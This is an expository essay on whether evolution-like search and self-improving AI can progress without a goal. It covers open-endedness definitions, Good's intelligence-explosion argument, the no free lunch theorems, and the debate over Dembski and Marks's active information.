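# Can evolution-like search and self-improving AI keep progressing without a goal to guide them?

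## What would it mean for a search to make progress without a goal?

In computer science, a search is a procedure that tries out candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the ones that do well. Evolution by natural selection works in much the same way. Since the 1950s, programmers have imitated it in software by copying programs with small errors and discarding the failures. AI developers now do something similar with language models, which write and test changes to the software behind later models. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a process in which an AI system improves itself and becomes better at doing so each time. Such a process might in principle end in superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work.

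Some people hold that a search with no goal and no knowledge of its problem must stall, and that an AI system left to itself would stall too. Others answer that natural selection had no goal either, and it has been running for more than three billion years. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "goal", and a word puzzle can show the difference.

### From WORD to GENE

In 1879 Lewis Carroll published a game in which the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every string along the way must be a real word. The biologist John Maynard Smith used the game in 1970 to explain how proteins evolve. His example goes from WORD to WORE, GORE, GONE and finally GENE (Ogbunugafor and Hartl, 2016, *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space*). Each word stands for a protein and each letter change for a mutation. The rule that every string must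 be a real word stands for the requirement that every protein along the way must still function.

The *search space* is the set of all candidates that a search could try. Here it contains every string of four letters, meaningful or not, for a total of 26 × 26 × 26 × 26, or 456,976. Each string has 100 neighbours, since any one of its four letters can change into any of 25 others. An *objective*, or fitness function, is a rule that gives each candidate a score, which the search tries to raise. Maynard Smith used a very crude rule that counts a string as functional if it means something and useless if it does not, which amounts to a score of one or zero.

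If each string's score is its height and similar strings sit side by side, the strings form a *fitness landscape*, an image the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Maynard Smith's version is a flat sea with flat islands, all the same height. A finer score would produce hills and valleys, and a search that accepts only upward steps could then get stuck on a low hill, separated from a higher one by a valley.

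Evolution moves across such a landscape by variation, selection and inheritance. A population might start as a hundred copies of WORD. Occasional copying errors produce WORE and WQRD. WQRD leaves no copies because it has no meaning, but WORE is copied, and later errors build on that change. After many rounds, the population has spread through part of the dictionary. It may reach GENE, but it may just as well reach LARD by way of WARD, because the process doesn't use either word as a target.

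How far the population gets depends on how the words are connected. Maynard Smith argued that molecular evolution would be impossible unless paths of this kind crossed a large part of the space. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* returns to his word game to compare two such paths, using the same loop and dictionary for both. The path from WORD to GENE runs through the well-connected middle of the dictionary, where a population travels easily. The path from OPUS to ARTS follows a narrow ridge that a population can hardly cross.

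### Three kinds of guidance

Suppose we replace the dictionary with a different score, the number of letters that a string shares, place for place, with GENE. WORD scores zero, WORE one, GORE two, GONE three and GENE four. The player may now pass through nonsense strings, so they can change the first letter until the score rises, then the second, and so on, and reach GENE within 100 tries in a space of nearly half a million strings. The search is this quick because whoever wrote the score already knew the answer and built it into the score. Knowledge of where the answer lies in the search space is called *target information*.

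The dictionary, by contrast, only separates words from non-words and favours no word over another. It is an *evaluator*, meaning anything that distinguishes better candidates from worse ones. Other searches may use a test suite, a proof checker, the rules of a game or a model's judgement. An evaluator can carry target information, as the letter count does, but it doesn't have to. For example, a proof checker can confirm a proof that nobody had thought of before.

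*Prior knowledge*, which machine learning researchers also call inductive bias, consists of the assumptions a method makes about a problem's structure before it tries any candidate. A player who expects English words to contain a vowel will not waste a turn on WQRD. Even the rule of changing one letter at a time relies on an assumption, because it helps only if a word's neighbours are more likely to be words than random strings are. This is true in English, but in a language whose words were chosen at random, changing one letter at a time would work no better than guessing random strings. The no free lunch theorems generalize this point by averaging a method's performance over all possible problems.

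Natural selection has no target. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, remarks that evolution works without any prior intelligence or forethought, and biologists would agree. But it does have an evaluator, which is survival and reproduction. Nobody designed this test, and it keeps changing because a creature's predators, parasites and competitors evolve too. It is harder to say whether the chemistry of life also amounts to a kind of prior knowledge. Either way, evolution is "unguided" only in the sense that it lacks target information.

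### What counts as open-ended

Researchers in artificial life, who build software worlds where programs reproduce and mutate, want to know why biological evolution has kept going. They call a process *open-ended* if it can keep producing new things that matter, with no fixed end point, but they have not agreed on what "matter" should mean.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "end", which can mean a stopping point or a goal. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) separates processes that do not stop from processes that have no specific objective. Biological evolution fits both descriptions, whereas a roll of the dice has no objective but soon stops. The word game fits both, but it is still a poor model of life because its dictionary is finite. A population that wanders through it for long enough will visit every word within reach, and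 after that it can only repeat them.

The most common definition therefore requires unending novelty. Tim Taylor, an artificial life researcher, defines an open-ended system as one that keeps evolving new forms instead of stopping at some optimal or stable position. He added that this need not imply any evolutionary progress, and he was right to do so, because novelty can be trivial. If the four-letter limit were lifted and longer strings left more copies, new adaptive traits would appear forever, but each would consist only of being a little longer than the last. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, mentions nearly the same case with strings of binary digits.

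A stricter definition requires that complexity keep rising. This excludes systems that merely shuffle simple forms, but it may exclude too much, since bacteria have produced plenty of novelty while staying simple. The computer scientist Alastair Channon objected at York that if rising complexity is part of the definition, nobody can ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to rise. Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that endless novelty seems necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, and that endless growth in complexity seems sufficient but not necessary. They also complain, fairly, that both definitions rely on words as hard to define as "open-endedness" itself.

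Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, bring in an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be organisms, designs or strategies. The observer has seen the first *t* of them and tries to predict number *T*; write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the error and E for its expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets two conditions:

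- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T* there is a still later *T*′ that is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: seeing more of the history always helps, so that E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

Two faulty televisions illustrate why the definition needs both conditions. One shows only static. The observer eventually learns what static is like, and after that nothing on the screen counts as new, even though no two frames match. The other jumps at random between unrelated channels. It keeps surprising the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The ever-longer strings would probably fail the definition too, since an observer soon learns to expect another digit.

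Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft: a mouse might find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would see nothing new. They count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players after training against itself, as open-ended for human experts, though its self-play would not surprise an oracle that already knew perfect play. The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants, stopped showing much that was new after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended only over that span. They accept that the definition depends on an observer, but reply that once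 someone chooses the observer, experiments can test whether a system is open-ended. They also claim that any superintelligence must be open-ended, which needs a separate argument.

### Why progress needs a measure

None of these definitions requires that anything get better. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise this objection to Hughes and colleagues in particular, because an agent can keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without acquiring anything that improves its performance. They propose to measure useful information instead, using the *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that earns that reward on average. An environment is open-ended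 if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time, so that it keeps improving and each improvement requires new knowledge.

The word game fails this standard under any scoring rule. Identifying one of its 456,976 strings takes at most about 18.8 bits, and no reward in the game can require more. Zhu and Van Roy prove that every finite set of actions fails too. An infinite set may not suffice either. If the actions' values are independent, learning about one gives the agent no information about the others, and the bit-equivalent grows at most logarithmically with time. Their example that meets the standard amounts to an infinite row of switches, each of which changes the reward by an unknown amount. Turning on a switch lowers the reward by one unit on average, but some switches raise it. An agent can keep finding switches that raise the reward and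 leave them on while it tests others, so its gains accumulate.

Whether the walk from WORD to GENE was progress depends on the measure. The number of letters shared with GENE rose steadily from zero to four, while the number shared with WORD fell. The dictionary score stayed at one for every word. Anyone who says that a search is making progress, or has stopped, has some measure in mind and should name it.

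*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, observes that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to specify in advance what to look at, even though an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody can fully anticipate. For example, a biologist listing what to look for in the age of bacteria would not have included language. Researchers can choose the measure afterwards, but then it is easy to pick one that makes the result look better.

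### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The hope that machines might improve themselves without limit is older than most of this research. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has three steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
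2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good expected such a machine by 2000. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, later defined recursive self-improvement as a gain in a system's capacity to improve, rather than a gain at a particular task.

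The second step bears on unguided search because of the word "better". A designer has to propose new designs and recognise which of them are improvements. Good mentions only designing and takes the recognising for granted, which in the word game would be like supplying a writer of new strings and assuming a dictionary. He could reply that judging designs is also an intellectual activity, so his machine would surpass people at it by definition. But engineers seldom judge a design by intellect alone, and instead build it and see whether it works.

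Two recent papers make the same point in general terms. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement, and holds that the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can improve. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) grants that a model working on its own output has plenty of candidates, but argues that the recursion does not by itself supply the criterion that makes a change an improvement.

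According to Chalmers, the third step assumes that we can compare the intelligence of different systems. It also assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis: that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a gain of 10% led to one of 5% and then to one of 2.5%, the explosion would fizzle out. The choice of measure also matters, since an argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

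### The two arguments

Sceptics start from the missing signal. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a fully closed self-improving system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where the echoes build into a wall of noise. Few sceptics set out their premises one by one, but the argument in its strong form runs roughly as follows:

1. A search that lacks target information, an evaluator and prior knowledge does no better than chance.
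2. An AI system that improves itself without outside help can draw only on what people built into it and on its own output.
3. Its own output adds no guidance of any of the three kinds.
4. What people built in can take the system only so far, and superintelligence lies further off.
5. Therefore an AI system cannot improve itself into superintelligence.

The opposing argument draws on biology and on the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. In the summary of Hughes and colleagues, Stanley and Lehman hold that the stepping stones to an ambitious result may not resemble the result, so that heading straight for it can lead to a dead end. The argument then goes:

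1. Natural selection had no target information and no foresight.
2. It produced human intelligence all the same, and it has not stopped producing new forms.
3. A search that collects whatever is novel and interesting can reach results that a search aimed at a fixed objective misses.
4. People can build AI systems that search in these ways, and such systems can work much faster than evolution did.
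5. Therefore the lack of a goal does not prevent an AI system from improving itself into superintelligence.

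## Can a search method beat chance without knowing anything about its problem?

The sceptical argument assumes that a search without target information, an evaluator or prior knowledge does no better than chance. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that even a search that scores every candidate it tries, and can use those scores to choose the next one, does no better than chance on average if every possible way of assigning scores to candidates counts equally.

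### The theorem and why it holds

The result requires the search space and the set of possible scores to be finite, as they are on any digital computer. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), it fails for functions on the real numbers except in a few extreme cases. The method must also never try the same candidate twice, or any repeats must be ignored. Ignoring repeats favours practical methods, most of which revisit candidates. If repeats counted, an evolving population full of copies would do worse than a program that works through the search space in order.

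The average runs over all possible objectives with equal weight. With *N* candidates and *k* possible scores there are kᴺ of them. Let *d* be a sequence of *m* scores, and let P(*d* | *f*, *m*, A) be the probability that method A obtains it in *m* tries on objective *f*. Then for any two methods A and B:

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, A) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, B), where both sums run over all objectives *f*.

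The two methods therefore tie on any performance measure that depends only on the scores they have found, such as the best score so far. On average, hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbour it can find, reaches high scores no sooner than a method that moves to the worst neighbour, and neither beats random guessing.

This is because, under this average, the scores a method has seen carry no information about the rest. Suppose it has tried *m* candidates. Among the objectives that match those scores, every possible combination of scores for the untried candidates appears exactly once. So whichever candidate the method tries next, each of the *k* possible scores occurs in the same share of those objectives. This is true at every step, so any method with fixed rules gets each possible sequence of *m* scores on exactly kᴺ⁻ᵐ objectives. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of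 such methods, so the result holds for it too.

Take three points, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which scores 0 or 1, and suppose the aim is to find a 1. There are eight objectives:

| Scores at *a*, *b*, *c* | Tries in the order *a*, *b*, *c* | Tries in the order *c*, *b*, *a* | Never falls from *a* to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none succeeds | none succeeds | yes |
| 001 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | no |
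| 011 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Both orders succeed on the first try for four objectives, on the second for two and on the third for one. The other four possible orders give the same counts. Seeing the first score doesn't help, because if *a* scores 0, four objectives remain, and *b* scores 1 in two of them and *c* in two.

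One method can win more often than another even when their averages are equal. *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms* (Radcliffe and Surry, 1995) shows this with the same eight objectives. The order *b*, *c*, *a* beats *a*, *b*, *c* on three objectives and loses on two, but the two losses add as many tries in total as the three wins save. In the same way, *c*, *a*, *b* beats *b*, *c*, *a*, and *a*, *b*, *c* beats *c*, *a*, *b*, so the three orders form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

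If we keep only the four objectives whose scores never fall from *a* to *c*, starting at *c* finds a 1 immediately on three of them, while starting at *a* does so on only one. On the four discarded objectives, the counts are reversed. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) reports a similar comparison with four points, 16 objectives and all 24 query orders. The full set showed the symmetry that the theorem requires. On new sets made by adding and subtracting the original objectives, some orders consistently did better than others.

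Even without knowing anything about its problem, a search method that keeps trying new candidates will go on finding better ones until it has exhausted the space, but only at the rate of blind guessing, which is very slow in a large space. If *n* of the *N* candidates are optimal and every arrangement is equally likely, finding the first optimal one takes (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1) tries on average (Igel and Toussaint, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*). Finding GENE among the 456,976 four-letter strings would take about 228,000 tries on average, compared with at most 100 using the letter-count score. The theorem also concerns only a finite number of tries, so *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility* treats it as compatible with a model of evolution in which fitness may rise without limit on some landscapes.

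Wolpert and Macready proved a second theorem for objectives that change between tries. After the first try, all search methods again perform equally when averaged over all the ways the objective could change.

### How well a method fits its problems

Wolpert and Macready also interpreted their result geometrically. Each method can be represented by a list that has, for each objective in table order, a 1 if the method succeeds at the first try and a 0 if it doesn't. Starting at *c* gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), and starting at *a* gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). A second list gives the probability of meeting each objective. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the method's chance of success at the first try.

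This total is the inner product of two vectors, one describing only the method and the other only the world. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions, so performance measures how well the method is aligned with the world. If all eight objectives are equally likely, the total is 1/2 for both methods. If only the four that never fall can occur, and they are equally likely, it is 3/4 for starting at *c* and 1/4 for starting at *a*. Wolpert and Macready think that years of research on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced methods aligned with the versions that interest researchers.

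Schumacher, Vose and Whitley later showed that a set of equally likely objectives gives no free lunch, meaning that all methods perform equally on average, if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the scores of any objective in it among the candidates always gives an objective that is also in the set. The three objectives with a single 1 form such a set. The four that never fall from *a* to *c* do not, because swapping the scores of *a* and *c* turns 001 into 100, which is not in the set.

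Few sets of objectives are closed under permutation. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets on three points are, but only 31 of the 65,535 on four points, and the share keeps shrinking rapidly. The problems people meet could still fall in those few sets, so Igel and Toussaint add a second argument. In most real search spaces, points have neighbours, and real objectives seldom jump across their full range from one neighbour to the next. A set of objectives with such a limit on steepness is never closed under permutation. The letter-count scores, for example, run from 0 to 4, but changing one letter never moves them by more than 1.

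### Real problems are not a uniform draw

Strauss and Balasubramanian conclude in *No Free Lunch* that a new search method that does better on a set of test problems must do worse, on average, on all the others. This matters only if those other problems come up, so *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on the automated design of algorithms, recommends looking for good methods for narrow classes of problems instead of one best method overall.

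Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the classes can be much wider than this suggests. They study supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. A related theorem shows that every such learner labels 50% of unseen examples correctly, averaged over all possible ways of sorting examples into two groups.

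Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas almost every random string needs a program about as long as itself. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least *j* bits shorter than the string is at most 2¹⁻ʲ, which for 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. Almost all the labellings in a uniform average therefore have no pattern. They prove that on such labels no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing once the dataset is large enough.

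Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. For image collections and most of the tables they tried, the compressed labels took up far less space than random labels would need. They then tested whether the networks themselves were biased towards simplicity. They rearranged tables about subjects such as clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no spatial structure, these networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was exponentially more likely to generate number sequences of low complexity. Untrained language models, with random weights, were also biased towards simple sequences.

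This is good evidence that not every problem needs its own specially designed method. The broad assumption that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones helps a lot with many different problems. But the networks still rely on that assumption, so they do not show that a learner can succeed without prior knowledge.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the uniform average does not describe the world. He uses it to compare methods, and objects to what people infer from its being unrealistic, because knowing that problems have some structure does not tell anyone which method suits that structure. A world in which scores tend to fall from *a* to *c* is just as far from uniform as one in which they tend to rise, but starting at *c* would be a mistake there. All methods also perform equally when averaged over all possible probability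 distributions on objectives.

Wolpert's most striking example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data, testing several learning methods on it and keeping the one that does best. Over all possible problems, keeping the one that does worst would win just as often. No scientist would choose that way, and Wolpert thinks their confidence in cross-validation reflects an assumption about the world that nobody has yet managed to write down.

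Goldblum and colleagues can reply that they did name a structure, simplicity, and found it in real data. But past experience alone cannot justify expecting the next problem to be simple too. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by applying the counting argument again, treating each past problem as one example and the next problem as the thing to predict. Every possible next problem is equally consistent with the past ones, so a learner that starts with no assumptions cannot get them from experience.

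A toy model of natural selection illustrates the point. Each creature has a fixed rule that takes any whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in that range. Every day the environment presents one number, and only creatures that return it unchanged survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors return those three unchanged. Their chances with a new number on the fourth day depend on the original population. If every possible rule was equally common, one survivor in 19 returns the new number unchanged, which is pure chance. If simple rules were more common, many of the survivors will have the rule "return the number unchanged", and they survive again.

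Selection in this model evaluates the creatures well, but it prepares them for new tests only if the original population was already biased in a helpful direction. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry gave life such a start, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. If so, the chemistry of life serves as prior knowledge that no one had to possess. However, the model has an infinite population and no mutation, so it describes how selection filters existing rules but not how evolution builds new ones.

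"Simple" also depends on the programming language, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose *accessibility* instead. Information is accessible if a short instruction can retrieve it from what is already available. *Hamlet* is a long text, but a reader who owns a copy can find it from the title alone. Ebtekar and colleagues consider an ideal learner that prefers accessible information, though no real computer could run it. They prove that it does worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival's code already contained information about the data.

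### What a bias costs

In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) define a search's bias towards a target as its average chance of hitting the target with one query, minus the chance for a random guess. The average runs over the possible "information resources", their term for whatever scores the candidates and gives the search its starting hints. Their central theorem is that a search with zero bias succeeds exactly as often as random guessing. The theorem also holds for sets of problems that are not closed under permutation, but it follows almost immediately from the definition, since zero bias means no advantage over a random guess.

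Under their conservation law, for any method and any fixed distribution of information resources, the biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero. If a search of the three points queries *c* half the time, and *a* and *b* a quarter of the time each, its bias is +1/6 towards *c* and −1/12 towards each of the others. In a large space, a search can strongly favour only a tiny fraction of the possible targets.

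This is compatible with what Goldblum and colleagues found. A learner that prefers simple patterns does very slightly worse, on average, across an enormous number of patternless problems, but those problems hardly ever arise. Nearly every problem that anyone wants to solve can belong to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The law also keeps the information resources the same while the target changes. If the score changes with the target, as the letter count does, one simple climbing method can find every target quickly. Active information is meant to measure, in bits, how much such a score helps the search.

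### Free lunches in self-play

When the task is to train a champion, some search methods beat others on average over all possible problems. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready analyse self-play, in which players train together to produce a champion that then faces an outside opponent. They judge the champion by its worst case, the payoff it receives if the opponent picks the most damaging reply.

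In the smallest example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and each combination pays the champion either 1/2 or 1. That makes 16 possible payoff tables, all equally likely. Suppose training has tested one reply to each move, and move 1 paid 1/2 while move 2 paid 1. The worst case for move 1 must be 1/2, because no payoff is lower. The worst case for move 2 is either 1/2 or 1, depending on the untested reply, and averages 3/4. Over all 16 tables, a champion that always picks the move with the better expected worst case gets an average worst-case payoff of 11/16, while one that always picks the move with the lower expected worst case gets 9/16.

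The original theorem does not apply because it measures performance only by the scores a method has already seen, while the champion's worst case also depends on replies that training never tested. A move's worst case can be no better than the lowest payoff seen for it so far, so the players can learn something about it from the payoffs they have seen. They can also save effort by no longer testing a move once any reply to it gives a lower payoff than the known worst case of another move.

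The choice of which replies to test also matters. Suppose there are n moves and n replies, and training allows only n tests. When n is large, testing every reply to a single move raises the worst-case payoff by about 37% on average, compared with no training. Testing one reply to each move raises it hardly at all.

These gains require no knowledge of which moves score well, but the method's design must use the fact that an opponent will look for the champion's weakest point. The gains are also averages over all possible games, most of which have no pattern. AlphaGo also trained by self-play, but Go has many patterns that a program can learn, so this result probably explains little of AlphaGo's strength.

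It does not extend to natural selection either. Species evolve in response to one another, but evolution does not train a champion for a final contest against an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready conclude that the original theorem still holds for typical biological coevolution, assuming as an approximation that populations never return to exactly the same state.

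## Does a search only give back information that was built into it?

The no free lunch theorems do not explain where a search that beats chance gets its advantage. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, have proposed a way to measure that advantage and a theory of where it comes from. In their view, a search can only pass on information it received from elsewhere, and Dembski traces that information to an intelligent source.

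Their work belongs to the intelligent design movement, which holds that a designer created living things. Dembski has long been a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, the movement's main think tank. Biologists overwhelmingly reject the movement's conclusion. According to a 2004 article from the National Center for Science Education in the United States, scientists who firmly support modern evolutionary theory outnumbered doubters by an estimated 142 to 1. The arithmetic may be sound even if the conclusion is not, so it is worth examining separately.

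### What a hint is worth

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, imagine a combination lock with five dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations, so a thief with eight tries and no hint opens it with probability 8/100,000. Let *p* be the chance of success for a blind search like this one, and *q* the chance for a search that has some help. They define three quantities, all in bits:

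- Endogenous information, the difficulty of the problem for a blind search: −log₂ *p*.
- Exogenous information, the difficulty that remains with the help: −log₂ *q*.
- Active information, the difference between them: log₂(*q*/*p*).

The lock has 13.6 bits of endogenous information, so opening it is about as hard as correctly calling 14 coin flips in a row. If the thief learns that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, *q* rises to 8/3,125, and the difficulty drops to 8.6 bits. The hint provides 5.0 bits of active information, one for each dial, because it halves the choices on each. A false hint provides negative active information. If the thief wrongly believes that the digits are all odd when they are all even, *q* is zero and the active information is minus infinity.

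Erik Tellgren, a critic of the pair, points out in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* that all three are simply probabilities of success on a logarithmic scale. They show how much better a search does than a chosen baseline. If the baseline is one try instead of eight, the lock has 16.6 bits of difficulty, and a thief who gets eight tries has 3 bits of active information even if he has learned nothing about the combination. Dembski and Marks accept this. They list repeated tries as one source of active information and note that other baselines are possible.

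### Where the weasel program keeps its answer

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how selection can accumulate small gains. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters drawn from 27 symbols (the letters and a space). There are about 10⁴⁰ such strings, so hitting the line with one random guess is a 133-bit problem, meaning the chance is about 1 in 2¹³³. The program starts from a random string, makes copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the line, and repeats.

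Dembski and Marks analyse a version that also freezes each letter once it is right. Its chance of having the whole line after *Q* guesses is (1 − (26/27)^*Q*)²⁸. With 100 guesses, that is about 52%, whereas the chance of hitting the whole line with 100 blind guesses is about 1 in 10³⁸. The active information is therefore 125.6 bits out of a possible 126.5. A player could do better by guessing a row of As, then a row of Bs, and so on, and would know the line after 26 guesses, however long it was.

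All of this help comes from the target line, which is stored in the program and compared with every string letter by letter. If a different line were stored, the same copying and choosing would find that one instead. If the comparison revealed only whether the whole string was right or wrong, the program would do no better than blind guessing. The help has the same source when the program doesn't freeze letters, and Dembski and Marks compare it to the children's game in which one player calls "warmer" or "colder". They are right that the weasel program relies on information about its target, as did the letter count that led from WORD to GENE.

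Most evolutionary programs are not like this. Wein (2002), in *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, a critique of an earlier book by Dembski, notes that Dawkins invented the program to illustrate a single point, and that in real optimisation nobody knows the solution beforehand. One of Dembski's own examples is a wire antenna that Edward Altshuler and Derek Linden designed with an evolutionary algorithm to radiate equally well in all directions over a hemisphere. No neat symmetrical shape does this, and the best designs were zigzag tangles. Dembski argued that the fitness function had supplied the information in the tangle. Wein replies that a fitness function defines the problem, not how to solve it. Altshuler and Linden had specified how the antenna should perform, and the physics of radio determined which shapes would perform that way.

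A program that learned to play checkers is harder for Dembski to explain. Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel began with 15 neural networks with random settings. In each generation, every network produced one altered copy, and all 30 then played a tournament, with one point for a win, none for a draw and minus two for a loss. The best 15 survived. The networks became very good players, although nobody had given them any strategy. Dembski said the hidden information lay in the programmers' decision to keep the same criterion for winning in every generation. Wein calls this absurd, since keeping a rule constant is the simplest thing a programmer can do.

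Wein is right that the rule contained no target information. By the definition, though, the active information was positive, because the networks ended up far better than random settings. It came from an evaluator, the game of checkers. Dembski and Marks distinguish knowledge of the target's location from knowledge of the search space's structure, but their measure adds everything up, including the number of tries. A total of 125 bits could mean that the programmer typed in the answer, or typed in a test with no idea what would pass it. That difference matters more than the total when asking whether a search can find what nobody knew.

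### The search for a search

If a good search needs help, somebody or something has to supply it. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) prove that, under certain assumptions, finding a good search is no easier than finding the original target.

In the lock example, the hint that all five digits are even is one of 32 possible hints that call each digit either even or odd, and only one of them is true. A thief who picks a hint at random has a 1/32 chance of picking the true one, and then an 8/3,125 chance of opening the lock. The product is 8/100,000, the same as with no hint. Finding the true hint among the 32 takes 5 bits of information, which is as much as the hint saves.

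In a later paper with Winston Ewert, Dembski and Marks generalise this by describing a search only by the probability that it ends at each candidate. The chance of hitting the target, averaged over all such distributions with equal weight, is *p*, the same as for a blind guess. At most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can therefore succeed with probability *q* or more, since otherwise the average would be higher than *p*. Picking one of these searches blindly is a problem of at least log₂(*q*/*p*) bits, which is the active information supplied by a search that succeeds with probability *q*.

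The 2010 paper contains a stronger result for small targets. On a grid of 16 squares with the target in one of them, a blind guess succeeds one time in 16. A proportion (1 − *q*)¹⁵ of all probability distributions over the squares give the right square a probability of at least *q*. Finding a search that doubles the chance of success therefore takes 2.9 bits of information, for a gain of only 1 bit. Quadrupling the chance takes 6.2 bits for a gain of 2, and raising it eightfold, to a half, takes 15 bits for a gain of 3. Finding a good search in this way is much harder than guessing the square.

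Dembski and Marks also mistakenly claim in the paper that when nothing is known about the target, any search other than a blind one will do worse on average. The blogger dieben (2012) shows in *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* that it will do equally well, because with *K* different guesses among *N* candidates, the chance of success averages *K*/*N* whatever the method. The error comes from averaging logarithms. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a player opens the left one three times out of four. The player's chance of winning is 3/4 if the prize is on the left and 1/4 if it is on the right, which averages to 1/2. The active information is +0.58 bits in the first case and −1 bit in the second, which averages to −0.21 bits even though the player wins just as often as with a coin toss.

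Dembski uses these theorems to argue for a designer. If a good search has to come from a search for a search, that one has to come from yet another, and so on. His earlier paper *The conservation of information* compares information to money, which leaves a trail and has to come from a prior source. In *Irreducible Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, he says the trail could end in information present from the start, brute chance, or an intelligence that does not reduce to anything else, which is the option he favours.

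The theorems do not support this last step. They do not mention intelligence, and the same reasoning applies to a designer, who also has to know which of the 32 hints is true. Dembski ends the regress by calling intelligence irreducible, but a physicist could just as easily end it at the laws of nature.

### The baseline and the landscape

Critics have concentrated on the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Wolpert called Dembski's chapter about the no free lunch theorems "written in jello", according to an email from Dembski in The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski "Displaces Darwinism" mathematically* (2005). (The Panda's Thumb is a blog that defends evolutionary biology.)

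Wein wrote about an older measure of Dembski's that used the same uniform baseline. He observes that a smooth ellipse would be extremely improbable if planets followed paths drawn at random from all possible ways of going round the Sun. By that standard, every orbit contains an enormous amount of information, yet gravity produces ellipses without a search. The number of bits also depends on which alternatives one lists. The weasel line would be a problem of 184 bits instead of 133 if one used the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard instead of 27 symbols.

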